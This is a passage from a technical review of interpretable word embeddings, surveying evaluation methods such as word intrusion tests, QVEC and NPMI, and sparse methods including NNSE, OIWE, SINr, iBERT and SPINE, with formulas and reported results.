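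QVEC is mainly meant to predict how useful vectors will be in other programs, and it does this well. Across 21 sets of vectors, its scores correlated at 0.88 with accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive. But a meaningless dimension hardly lowers the score. Extra dimensions also raise it, so QVEC can't be used to compare vectors of different lengths.

*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) corrected this with QVEC-CCA. It looks for the weighted combination of dimensions and the weighted combination of categories that correlate most strongly with each other, so its score doesn't change when the axes rotate. This helps when measuring what information the vectors contain, but it means QVEC-CCA can't measure whether individual dimensions are interpretable, because a readable set of axes and an unreadable rotation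 of it get the same score.

All these scores depend on categories someone chose. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) calls this subjectivity the most common problem with QVEC. People can also group words in ways that no list includes. Şenel and colleagues point out that *sun*, *lemon* and *honey* share a colour, and that *snail*, *tractor* and *tortoise* are all slow. A dimension for slow things would be easy to understand but get a low score.

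A larger list reduces the problem. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues label dimensions using ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "lemons are yellow". They describe it as much larger and richer than SEMCAT but also noisier.

### Language models as judges

A language model can take the word intrusion test in place of a person. Musil and Mareček gave GPT-3.5 five words at a time and told it to name the one that didn't fit. Because the model tended to pick words in certain positions, they presented each list five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and counted the intruder as found if the model picked it at least three times.

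GPT-3.5 found the intruder in 28% of the lists from word2vec, compared with 31% for people. After independent component analysis was used to change the axes, the figures were 46% and 42%. By both measures, the new axes were more interpretable, but the model's scores suggested a larger difference. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because guessing would succeed on about 6% of the lists for the model, under the three-out-of-five rule, and 20% for a person. The model's lists also differed from those given to people in using four words drawn at random from the top 20.

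Similar totals don't show that a model and a person find the same dimensions interpretable. To check this, both have to judge the same items. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Suppose people and the model each find the intruder in 80% of lists. Even if their successes were unrelated, they would both succeed or both fail on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the lists. An observed agreement of 70% would then give a kappa of only 0.06. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) measured how closely language models agreed with people when rating themes in written text. The best of several models, Sonnet 3.5, reached a kappa of 0.44, which counts as moderate. The models agreed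 more with each other than with people, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

Some methods don't plant an intruder. In *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023), a chatbot suggests a one-word name for a list and then picks out every word that doesn't fit the name. If it rejects two words out of ten, the list scores 0.8. Unlike the ordinary intrusion test, this checks whether the list can be named. But there is no known right answer, so the score depends entirely on the chatbot's judgement.

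A model can also rate how closely the words are related, though this may miss differences that matter to people. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave the top rating, "very related", to topics about students, freedom, women and Russia, although people interpreted these topics differently and agreed much less about some than others. Current models are far more capable than those in these studies and may be better judges, but they need the same checks.

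### Do the scores measure interpretability?

The best evidence on whether automatic scores match human judgement comes from topic models. The standard automatic score there is normalised PMI, or NPMI, which measures how strongly two top words a and b tend to occur together:

NPMI(a,b) = log[ P(a,b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] / −log P(a,b)

An influential 2014 study found that NPMI agreed with people's ratings and intrusion results, especially when averaged over all of a model's topics. Developers then largely stopped testing their models on people. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined forty papers on neural topic models. All claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation.

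Hoyle and colleagues then compared one classical and two neural topic models on articles from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. NPMI ranked one model above another in cases where human ratings and the intrusion test found no clear difference. One neural topic, *spore*, *basidia*, *spores*, *mycologist* and *hyphae*, had an NPMI of 0.46. A classical topic, *album*, *band*, *music*, *song* and *released*, had only 0.29, though far more people would understand it. Hoyle and colleagues suspect that NPMI unfairly favors neural models, since many of them use word embeddings, which approximate a table of PMI values. These models may therefore score well without producing topics that are any clearer to a reader.

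*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a specialised field. Five philosophy students took the intrusion test on 330 topics from 18 topic models of philosophy of science articles, and their results didn't always agree with automatic coherence scores. Neither study tested word vectors, but both give reason to distrust automatic scores that no one has compared with human judgements on similar material. DistRatio is also weak because it relies on the embedding it evaluates.

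The human test has weaknesses too. People can sometimes find the intruder without understanding the dimension. In the example about the house, *quickly* is the only adverb, so it would stand out among any five nouns. Chang and colleagues told their judges to focus on meaning and ignore grammar. Prouteau and colleagues chose intruders that were about as frequent as the top words, so that people couldn't spot them by frequency.

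People may also fail because they don't know the words. One of the lists from Sun and colleagues is *poisson*, *parametric*, *markov*, *bayesian*, *stochastic* and *jodel*. This is easy for a statistician, but others may not see why *jodel*, an aircraft company, doesn't belong. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because their early tests required too much encyclopedic knowledge, and Hoyle and colleagues asked their judges whether they knew the words.

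A list of words can be coherent and still hard to name. In one dimension from Murphy and colleagues, the top words are *nosy*, *averse*, *leery*, *unsympathetic* and *snotty*. Most people would notice if *Bristol* were among them, but they might struggle to say what the dimension stands for.

Both the intrusion test and the SEMCAT score use only the words with the most extreme values, although in a dense vector every word has a value on every dimension. On dimension 133 of Şenel and colleagues' GloVe vectors, words about cars have almost the same average as the whole vocabulary (−0.08 and −0.04), but a much smaller standard deviation (0.15 and 0.35). The Bhattacharyya distance between the two distributions is about 0.16, and the highest for any category and dimension is 0.63. So the dimension contains information about cars, but it is in the middle of the range and can't be found by reading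 the top words.

These scores also don't penalise repetition, so three hundred dimensions about cooking could all pass the intrusion test. For topic models, Prouteau and colleagues propose a test in which people see eight words and decide whether they come from one topic or two. If people often can't tell, the topics overlap. The results agreed fairly well with an automatic measure, the number of distinct top words divided by the total number of top words.

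Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the procedures vary. For the intrusion test, researchers have used five or six words, three to eight judges, and either the average or the majority answer. Automatic scores vary as well. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, report a DistRatio of 0.99 for a ready-made set of GloVe vectors, while Sun and colleagues report 1.07 for GloVe vectors they trained themselves. Xia and Zhu's printed formulas also swap the two distances, though their description in words is correct. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers therefore means very little, and comparisons within a single study are the most reliable.

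### From dimensions to whole vectors

Even a perfect score on every dimension wouldn't guarantee vector-level interpretability, which concerns a word's whole vector. These are the five strongest dimensions for *motorbike* in one of Murphy and colleagues' sparse models:

| Weight | Some of the top words |
|---|---|
| 0.69 | bike, mtb, bikes, harley, motorcycle |
| 0.35 | canoe, raft, scooter, kayak, skateboard |
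| 0.15 | sedan, dealership, dealerships, dealer, convertible |
| 0.10 | attorney, malpractice, lawyer, attorneys, lawyers |
| 0.08 | earnhardt, speedway, irl, indy, racing |

Each list is coherent enough to do well in an intrusion test. But the lawyers make sense only to a reader who thinks of the lawsuits that follow accidents. Words in this model also have about 51 active dimensions on average, so there may be dozens more dimensions to explain.

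The same problem occurs in dense vectors. Xia and Zhu list some of the top words on the strongest GloVe dimensions for *Internet*. One group is *intelligence*, *government* and *foreign*, which are clearly related to each other but reveal little about the internet.

An average over dimensions also doesn't show how many of a particular word's active dimensions are unreadable. Suppose 80% of the dimensions are readable and each word's active dimensions are a random selection. The chance that all of a word's active dimensions are readable is then 33% if it has five and about 1 in 70,000 if it has 50.

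## Can vectors be trained to have interpretable dimensions?

Training can produce interpretable dimensions if it restricts the values vectors can contain. Most such methods forbid negative values, push most values to zero, or do both, so that each dimension describes a limited set of words. Nobody names the dimensions in advance, but a person can often name them after training by reading their top words. In intrusion tests, the two most successful methods score above 90%, compared with about 30% for ordinary word2vec. These vectors can match dense ones on word similarity, though some need more dimensions to do so and some do worse on analogies.

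### Non-negative sparse embedding

Murphy and colleagues call their method non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE). It starts from a table X with one row per word and, like SVD, factorises it into smaller tables. NNSE looks for the two tables A and D that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD‖² + λ‖Aᵢ‖₁ )

where no value in A may be negative and no row of D may be longer than 1.

Each row of the dictionary D is a pattern, a combination of input values that many words share. Aᵢ, the new vector of word i, contains the weight of each pattern in that word, and AᵢD is the weighted sum of the patterns. The first term is the squared difference between this sum and the word's original row, so it is small when the patterns reproduce the word well. The second term adds up the word's weights and multiplies the total by λ, which Murphy and colleagues set to 0.05. Without the limit on the rows of D, the program could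 double every pattern and halve every weight, which would halve the second term and leave AᵢD unchanged.

The penalty makes many weights exactly zero. With a single pattern d of length 1, the best weight for word i is

a = max( 0, Xᵢ·d − λ/2 )

so a pattern whose dot product with the word is below 0.025 gets no weight at all. If the penalty used the square of the weight instead, the best positive weight would be Xᵢ·d / (1 + λ). That formula shrinks small weights but doesn't remove them.

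Both restrictions depend on where the axes point, so the axes can no longer be rotated freely. In the earlier example, the 45° turn moves *car* from (0, 2) to (−1.41, 1.41), but NNSE forbids negative values. Because *dog* and *car* each lie exactly on an axis, any other turn also gives at least one of them a negative value, unless it only swaps the two axes.

Forbidding negative values is not always enough to determine the axes. If the only words were at (2, 1) and (1, 2), the axes could turn by up to 27° in either direction before a value became negative. The penalty then favors turning them until one of the words lies on an axis, which reduces the sum of the weights from 6 to 5.4. An axis that points at a group of similar words gives each of them one large weight instead of several medium ones, which is probably why so many of the axes are readable.

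The result can still vary between runs because the objective can have several good solutions. If two patterns are nearly identical, giving the weight to either one works almost equally well. Xia and Zhu criticise sparse methods of this type for tending to give different results each time.

### How well NNSE works

For the experiment, Murphy and colleagues took grammatical contexts from 16 billion words of web text and word-document counts from 10 million web pages. They turned both into PPMI values and compressed each table to 1,000 dimensions with SVD. Joining the two tables gave an input X with 35,560 rows, one per word, and 2,000 columns. NNSE could in principle work directly on the counts, but the compressed input needed much less computation. NNSE allows negative values in D because SVD values are often negative, and a sum of patterns without negative values could not reproduce them.

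So the readable dimensions come from 2,000 dimensions that are themselves hard to read. The information was already in the SVD vectors, and NNSE distributes it differently. These are the results of the intrusion test, with the number of active dimensions per word in the NNSE vectors:

| Dimensions | Intruder found, NNSE | Intruder found, SVD | Active dimensions per word, NNSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.0% | 44.0% | 9.0 |
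| 300 | 92.3% | 46.3% | 28.8 |
| 1,000 | 85.7% | 27.7% | 51.1 |

With only 50 dimensions, each NNSE dimension has non-zero values for 6,422 words on average, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that each dimension has to combine several concepts. With 1,000 dimensions, the average falls to 1,818 words. They report that 99.95% of the values are then zero, but this is probably a misprint. The average word has non-zero values in 51 of the 1,000 dimensions, so about 95% of the values should be zero.

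As dimensions are added to NNSE vectors, the share of zeros rises, but so does the number of nonzero dimensions for each word. A longer vector is therefore sparser but takes more effort to read as a whole.

The strongest SVD dimension for *pear* had no recognisable theme, but the word's five strongest NNSE dimensions are much clearer:

| Weight | Some of the top words |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | raspberry, peach, pear, mango, melon |
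| 0.25 | peaches, apricots, pears, cherries, blueberries |
| 0.10 | birch, fir, spruce, pine, elm |
| 0.08 | kreme, pillsbury, falafel, brownie, pretzel |
| 0.07 | patties, slices, cubes, tacos, wedges |

A pear is a fruit, it grows on a tree, and people eat it in slices. The first two dimensions are nearly duplicates, since one has singular fruit names and the other has plural ones.

Murphy and colleagues measured accuracy on two sets of similarity ratings, two tests of sorting nouns into categories, and the TOEFL synonym questions. The best NNSE vectors did about as well as the best SVD vectors. But SVD performed best with 200 to 300 dimensions, while NNSE needed about 1,000 and did far worse than SVD with few dimensions. SVD can use every dimension for every word, so it fits more information into each dimension.

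They also tested the vectors on brain scans of nine people who were thinking about the properties of 60 everyday objects. They trained a linear model to predict the scans from the word vectors of 58 objects, then checked whether it could match the two remaining scans to the right words. The best scores for NNSE and SVD were again almost identical.

Accuracy and interpretability are highest at different vector sizes. Increasing the vectors from 300 dimensions to 1,000 lowers the intrusion score by about seven points, although the score is still three times that of SVD.

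None of these tests included analogies, and a later experiment suggests that NNSE is weak on them. In *Sparse Word Embeddings Using ℓ1 Regularized Online Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) ran NNSE directly on a PPMI table with 40,000 contexts. NNSE answered 28.6% of the Google analogies correctly, compared with 53.0% for the PPMI table. NNSE scored higher than the table on all three sets of ratings, including 68.6 to 62.4 on WordSim353. The experiment used 300 dimensions, well below the number NNSE needs, so the loss on analogies might be smaller with 1,000.

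### Word2vec without negative numbers

NNSE has to keep the whole input table available while it trains, which takes a lot of memory. Word2vec avoids this by reading the text a little at a time. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, added the ban on negative values to skip-gram and called the result OIWE. After each training step, the program replaces any negative number with zero:

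x ← max( 0, x + γg )

Here x is one number in a vector, g is the change that would improve the prediction, and γ is the size of the step.

OIWE's ban on negative values encourages zeros, even without a penalty for nonzero values. Words and contexts share one set of vectors, so every dot product is at least zero, and the sigmoid function σ gives every pair a probability of at least 0.5. A false pair reaches that minimum only when its dot product is exactly zero, which means that the two words have no active dimension in common. Training therefore moves unrelated words onto different dimensions.

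The ban on negative values also changes the table that skip-gram approximates. In the earlier derivation, the ideal dot product was PMI − log k. If the dot product can't be negative, the ideal becomes max(PMI − log k, 0), which is the shifted PPMI that Levy and colleagues tested. Like a PPMI table, OIWE therefore loses most of the information about which words appear together less often than chance would predict.

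Replacing negative numbers with zero can move a vector in a different direction from the one intended. If a step would make 40 of the 300 values negative, for example, the program stops those 40 at zero but moves the other 260 by the full amount. Luo and colleagues' improved version first checks how many positive values a step would turn negative. If there are five or more out of 300, it multiplies the step size by 0.6 and checks again, until there are fewer than five or the step reaches a minimum size.

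Luo and colleagues trained all three kinds of vector on text8, a small sample of Wikipedia. The first row gives intrusion scores, and the others are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Test | Skip-gram | OIWE, simple version | OIWE, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | 32.6 | 61.4 | 94.8 |
| WordSim353, similarity | 67.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Rubenstein and Goodenough, 65 pairs | 50.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 |
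| MEN | 52.6 | 57.6 | 56.7 |

Forbidding negative values raises the intrusion score to 61, and the more careful steps raise it by another 33 points. How a program enforces a restriction can therefore affect the score as much as the restriction itself.

The improved version also beats skip-gram on all three sets of ratings, but the ban on negative values may not be the reason. OIWE adjusts the step size for each word separately and uses one set of vectors for both words and contexts, so each word's vector is updated more often. Both changes could help on such a small collection, and Luo and colleagues did not try them in ordinary skip-gram. They also report higher similarity scores than NNSE, but they copied the NNSE scores from Murphy and colleagues, who used different text.

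OIWE is harder to tune than skip-gram because its scores generally fall faster when the number of dimensions changes from 300 to 200 or 400. On the MEN test, however, increasing the number from 300 to 400 raises the improved version's score from 56.7 to 68.7, so the best size for one test may be a poor choice for another.

### Word2vec with a penalty

Sun and colleagues did the reverse. They allowed negative values but added the penalty from NNSE to CBOW, the word2vec method that predicts a word from its neighbours. Training then maximises

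L_CBOW − λ Σ_w ‖w‖₁

where L_CBOW is the usual objective and ‖w‖₁ adds up the numbers in a word's vector, ignoring their signs. A rotation leaves L_CBOW unchanged but not the penalty. For *dog*, *car* and *horse*, the sum is 7 on the original axes and about 8.5 after the 45° turn.

Adding the penalty to word2vec's usual training algorithm doesn't produce zeros. Each step relies on a few words of text, so it is noisy, and a number close to zero keeps jumping from one side to the other without landing on it. Sun and colleagues therefore used an algorithm called regularized dual averaging. For every number in a word's vector, the program keeps the average ḡ of all the changes that the text has called for so far. The number is zero as long as

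|ḡ| ≤ λ / #(w)

where #(w) is how often the word occurs. If the changes are +3, −2, +1 and −2, their average is zero and the number stays at zero. If they are +3, +2, +1 and +2, the average is 2, and the number becomes non-zero if the threshold is lower than that. A dimension becomes active for a word only when the evidence points consistently in one direction.

The objective has a gap that NNSE closes. Nothing limits the length of the context vectors, so in principle the program could make them longer and the word vectors shorter, which would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction. In practice, the method still worked well enough to set 90% of the values to zero, leaving about 30 active dimensions per word out of 300. With a billion words of Wikipedia as training text, the scores were:

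| Test | CBOW | Sparse CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Google analogies | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| WordSim353 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SimLex-999 | 38.8 | 44.5 |
| Rare Words | 45.2 | 42.3 |
| Average | 56.2 | 56.3 |

The averages are equal, but the score rises by nearly six points on SimLex-999 and falls by about three on both analogies and rare words. Most of the loss on analogies comes from questions about meaning, where the score falls from 79.4% to 73.2%. Sun and colleagues found that sparse CBOW performs about as well as CBOW on analogies if fewer than 85% of the values are zero. The small gain on WordSim353 means little, because they chose λ using part of that test set.

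The evidence that Sparse CBOW's dimensions are interpretable is weaker than for NNSE or OIWE because Sun and colleagues did not give people an intrusion test. Sparse CBOW's DistRatio is 1.39, compared with 1.09 for CBOW and 1.55 for NNSE, but this measure may favour sparse vectors. The printed examples are more persuasive. The top words on one Sparse CBOW dimension are *hugely*, *enormously*, *immensely*, *wildly* and *tremendously*, while those on a typical CBOW dimension are *beat*, *finish*, *wedding*, *prize* and *read*. Words can still have negative values on Sparse CBOW's dimensions, and Sun and colleagues list only the top words. They suggest that NNSE's DistRatio may be higher because its values cannot be negative.

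### Groups of words as dimensions

SINr restricts the dimensions more than any of these methods, because each one has to be a group of context words. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, describe the current version. The program first builds a network in which every word is a node, and a link between two words has a weight equal to the number of times they occur together. It removes links between words that co-occur less often than chance predicts. A standard algorithm called Louvain then divides the network into communities, which are groups of words with more links among themselves than chance would produce. Each community becomes a dimension, and the value of word u on dimension i is

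value(u,i) = co-occurrences of u with words in community i / all co-occurrences of u

Suppose six of *mint*'s ten co-occurrences in the network are with words in a cooking community, three are with words in a guitar community and one is with a word in a coin community. Its vector then has the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on these dimensions and zero on all others.

SINr is thus a count-based method that merges the columns of a co-occurrence table. Every dimension is the sum of a known list of columns, so no value can be negative and the dimensions can't be rotated. Merging can also reduce the problem explicit vectors have with synonyms, because *vet* and *veterinarian* contribute to the same dimension if they are in the same community. But each context word belongs to only one community, so *bank* can't be in both a money group and a river group.

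On the British National Corpus (about 100 million words), SINr produced 8,454 dimensions. It scored 0.66 on MEN and 0.62 on WordSim353, compared with 0.72 and 0.65 for word2vec. When a program used the vectors to sort 200 nouns into 17 categories, 75.5% ended up in the right group with SINr and 83.2% with word2vec. SINr was somewhat less accurate but needed only about a third of word2vec's processor time.

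SINr is also more stable than word2vec. Between two runs of word2vec on the same text, 38% to 50% of a word's nearest neighbours change, while far fewer change with SINr. This makes it safer to draw conclusions from a SINr dimension, because a similar one will probably exist in the next run.

### How people rated SINr

Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, tested an earlier version of SINr on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. Nineteen master's students in language processing saw three top words and an intruder. One list had *Intel*, *microprocesseur*, *processeur* and the intruder *garder* ("to keep"). The students could also say that they were hesitating between two words or that all four seemed related. For comparison, the test included SPINE, which turns finished word2vec vectors into sparse ones. The answers were divided as follows:

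| Answer | SINr, 4,708 dimensions | SINr, 22,807 dimensions | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, and right | 35% | 31% | 36% |
| Sure, but wrong | 12% | 18% | 14% |
| Hesitated, intruder among the two | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Hesitated, both wrong | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| All four words related | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| No connection between the words | 15% | 14% | 19% |

The 35% score is low, given that guessing gives 25%, but the students did not have to choose a single word. When they were sure of their answer for the smaller SINr model, they were right 74% of the time (35 out of 47). When they hesitated between two words, the intruder was one of them 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many dimensions therefore have a recognisable theme, though often not one clear enough for people to be certain.

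The large vocabulary probably made the test much harder. SPINE had scored 75% in its designers' own test, which used only the 15,000 most frequent words and offered no option to hesitate. The 92% for NNSE and 95% for OIWE also come from easier conditions, so they don't show that those methods are more interpretable than SINr. Even the comparison with SPINE is slightly unequal, because SINr dimensions with many active words were more likely to be selected.

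The 2024 paper repeats these results and compares SINr's 62% with 26% for word2vec. This comparison is too generous to SINr, because the 62% includes hesitations and lists in which all the words seemed related, while the 26% comes from an ordinary intrusion test on the smaller English vocabulary. The closest SINr equivalent to word2vec's 26% is 35%.

The number of communities affects both accuracy and readability. When Prouteau and colleagues ran the earlier version on the British National Corpus, it scored 0.63 on MEN with 67,260 communities but only 0.51 with 4,674. Having fewer communities makes each one larger and less specific, which hides differences between words. The students, however, did slightly better with fewer dimensions. The current version reaches 0.66 with 8,454 dimensions, which suggests that better communities can reduce the conflict between accuracy and readability. However,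 the published human results appear to come only from the earlier version.

### A few senses for each word

The vectors so far are static. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, apply a related restriction to a language model that computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Their model gives every token (a word or part of a word) eight "sense vectors", which are the same in every sentence. A transformer then decides how much each of them counts in the current sentence. The vector for position i is

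oᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ α(ℓ,i,j) · c(xⱼ)_ℓ

where c(xⱼ)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the token at position j, and the weight α(ℓ,i,j) can't be negative. Anand and colleagues call the mixture sparse, although the training objective has no penalty like the one in NNSE.

In iBERT, readers interpret senses rather than individual dimensions. The 768 numbers in each sense vector are unlabeled, like those in a word2vec vector. Readers can examine a token's eight senses one by one, but a 20-token sentence combines up to 160 sense vectors.

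To see what the senses learn, Anand and colleagues trained the model on pairs of writing styles, such as formal and informal. They compared it with a BERT model that they had trained on the same data. These are the scores of one of the best versions, with texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Test | BERT | iBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising 45 contrasts in style | 31.6 | 38.3 |
| Telling opposite styles apart | 91.5 | 92.8 |
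| Deciding whether two texts have the same author | 60.6 | 58.2 |

A version that keeps only the strongest sense of each text would be the easiest to read, but it scored 28.5 on the first test, below BERT.

The gains also depend on having clear examples of style. When the training data showed only which texts had the same author, the score for telling opposite styles apart fell to 27.5 for BERT and about 8 for iBERT. Anand and colleagues suspect that BERT did better by using topic as a clue to style. This is doubtful, because guessing between two options should score 50. Both models systematically chose the wrong option, perhaps because they matched texts by topic, and iBERT chose wrongly more often.

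Some senses seem to specialise. Anand and colleagues link one to humour, sarcasm and metaphor, and another to misspellings and missing capitals. Removing the second sense brought texts with these features 66% closer to normal texts and had little effect on other styles. Across the eight senses, the corresponding figure ranges from 7% to 66%, so the separation is far from complete.

A second check, in which Anand and colleagues measured how well each sense alone could detect a style, gives less support. The sense they link to missing capitals was one of the two worst at detecting them (84%, compared with 98% for the best). Six of the eight senses detected emojis equally well. Several senses therefore often contain information about the same style, even when removing one of them has a large effect.

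iBERT has 171 million parameters instead of BERT's 150 million and runs about 2% slower. It is also worse at predicting hidden words, the task on which both models first train. Its final loss, where lower is better, was 1.34 compared with 1.22 for short texts, and 1.29 compared with 1.09 for texts of up to 512 tokens. Anand and colleagues did not run an intrusion test, so no one has measured whether people find the senses as clear as the dimensions of NNSE.

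## Can a finished dense embedding be rewritten as sparse features?

The training methods above need a large collection of text, or counts taken from one, but people often have only the finished vectors, such as the downloadable GloVe and word2vec files. Several methods convert these into longer, sparse vectors whose dimensions are much easier to interpret. In the more favourable intrusion tests, people find the intruder about 70% to 80% of the time. The sparse vectors usually work about as well as the originals as input to simple classifiers, but they are worse for similarity and much worse for analogies.

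The underlying technique, sparse coding, represents each dense vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary, and the weights become the new vector. The dictionary contains more vectors than the dense vector has dimensions. NNSE also learns a dictionary, but from a table based on counts.

Suppose that an embedding has only two dimensions, while its words come from four topics. The dictionary has one item for each topic:

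| Item | Vector |
|---|---|
| animals | (1, 0) |
| food | (0.6, 0.8) |
| vehicles | (0, 1) |
| law | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The word *chicken* has the dense vector (1.6, 0.8). With two items and positive weights, there are three ways to produce it exactly:

| Combination | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 × animals + 1 × food | 2.0 |
| 1.6 × animals + 0.8 × vehicles | 2.4 |
| 2.67 × animals + 1.33 × law | 4.0 |

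Sparse coding selects the combination with the smallest sum, so the new vector is (1, 1, 0, 0). Someone reading the two original numbers would have concluded that a chicken is partly a vehicle. In practice the program must also learn the dictionary, because nobody knows in advance which directions correspond to topics.

### Sparse overcomplete vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, look for the dictionary D and the sparse vectors aᵢ that minimise

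Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖²

where xᵢ is the dense vector of word i. As in NNSE, the first term measures the error in reproducing the vector, and the second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The third keeps the dictionary items short, which NNSE does with a fixed limit.

The penalty on the weights also makes the reproduction less accurate. With λ = 1, the value Faruqui and colleagues used for GloVe, both of *chicken*'s weights fall from 1 to 0.69. The dictionary then gives (1.1, 0.55) instead of (1.6, 0.8).

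"Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations" (Faruqui et al., 2015) converted GloVe and skip-gram vectors from 300 to 3,000 dimensions, and two shorter embeddings from 50 to 500 and from 48 to 960. More than 90% of the new values were zero, but a GloVe vector still had about 270 nonzero values per word, nearly as many as the original 300.

A binary variant forbids negative weights and then replaces every positive weight with 1, so a word either has a feature or lacks it. It takes this shortcut because finding the best zeros and ones directly would be far too slow. With 100,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, there are 100 million yes-or-no choices. The shortcut discards how strongly a word has each feature.

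Seven tests compared the vectors before and after. One was the SimLex-999 ratings, and the others were classification tasks such as judging film reviews or recognising what type of answer a question needs. The average scores were:

| Starting vectors | Original | Sparse | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global Context (50 dimensions) | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
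| Multilingual (48 dimensions) | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

The gains came mainly from the classification tasks. On SimLex-999, sparse coding raised the GloVe score by two points and lowered the skip-gram score by two. The classifiers had a single weight per input number, so they could draw finer distinctions with ten times as many inputs. This probably explains much of the improvement. Consistent with this, the shortest starting vectors gained the most.

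For the intrusion test, Faruqui and colleagues took 25 dimensions from each of the four embeddings and showed the word lists to three judges. The judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. The paper's text calls this a rise in agreement between judges, but its table lists these figures as accuracy. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%. The 57% is unusually high for dense vectors, perhaps because the test used the dimensions whose values varied most instead of a random sample.

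### SPINE

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the dictionary calculation with an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The network first turns the dense vector x into a middle layer z, and then tries to recover x from z:

z = f(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

The function f sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1. The middle layer has 1,000 values, compared with 300 in the input, and becomes the new word vector. Training minimises the sum of three losses.

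The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between x and x̂. The average sparsity loss applies to each dimension h whose average value over the vocabulary, ρ_h, is above 0.15:

Σ_h ( max(0, ρ_h − 0.15) )²

The partial sparsity loss sums z_h · (1 − z_h) over a word's dimensions and averages the result over words. Each term is zero when z_h is 0 or 1 and largest when z_h is 0.5.

The third loss, partial sparsity loss, penalizes values between 0 and 1, which the second loss allows if their average meets the target. For example, a dimension with the value 0.15 for every word meets the target average but isn't sparse, and its partial sparsity loss is 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13 per word. A dimension that is 1 for 15% of words and 0 for the rest has the same average, but both of its sparsity losses are zero.

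Subramanian and colleagues tested the result on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. They selected 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random and had three workers look for the intruder among five words. The majority answer counted, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For comparison, they made 1,000-dimensional sparse overcomplete vectors from the same embeddings. The percentages of intruders found were:

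| Starting vectors | Original | Sparse overcomplete | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| word2vec | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |

SPINE's lead is large, but the comparison favours it because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings with an automatic measure of coherence, which is close to what the workers judged. For the sparse overcomplete vectors, they used settings recommended for another purpose. In a later test with 3,000 dimensions and different starting vectors, people found 77% of the intruders in sparse overcomplete vectors. The same method can therefore score anywhere from 28% to 77%, depending on the vectors, the settings and the test.

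The dimensions also separate different uses of a word. For *remote*, one of the strongest SPINE dimensions made from word2vec has the top words *villages*, *hamlet* and *huts*, and another has *button*, *click* and *keyboard*.

The next table gives the accuracy of classifiers that used the vectors as input, and 100 times the correlation with human similarity ratings. "Sparse" means the sparse overcomplete vectors. The noun phrase task is to decide how three words group together, as in *(blood pressure) medicine* and *local (phone company)*.

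| Task | GloVe | Sparse | SPINE | word2vec | Sparse | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 71.4 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Question types | 82.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Sports news | 95.5 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Religion news | 79.4 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Computer news | 71.7 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Noun phrases | 73.1 | 70.3 | 74.9 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
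| Similarity ratings | 66.8 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 62.8 |

SPINE improves on GloVe in six of the seven rows but on word2vec in only three. On the similarity ratings, it scores two points below GloVe and nearly six below word2vec. That test compares the vectors directly, so no classifier can learn to compensate for their errors.

### Dictionaries made of words

After sparse coding or SPINE, someone still has to work out what each dimension means. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this step by using the vectors of ordinary words as the dictionary instead of learning one, so every dimension already has a name.

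Templeton started with 300-dimensional fastText vectors. A program kept about 11,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives from the 30,000 most frequent words, then selected 3,000 of them one by one, each time choosing a word that was similar to many others but different from those already selected. Templeton also added 11 grammatical items, such as the average vector of all nouns and the average difference between plural and singular forms. Without these items, each selected word had captured a mixture of grammar and meaning.

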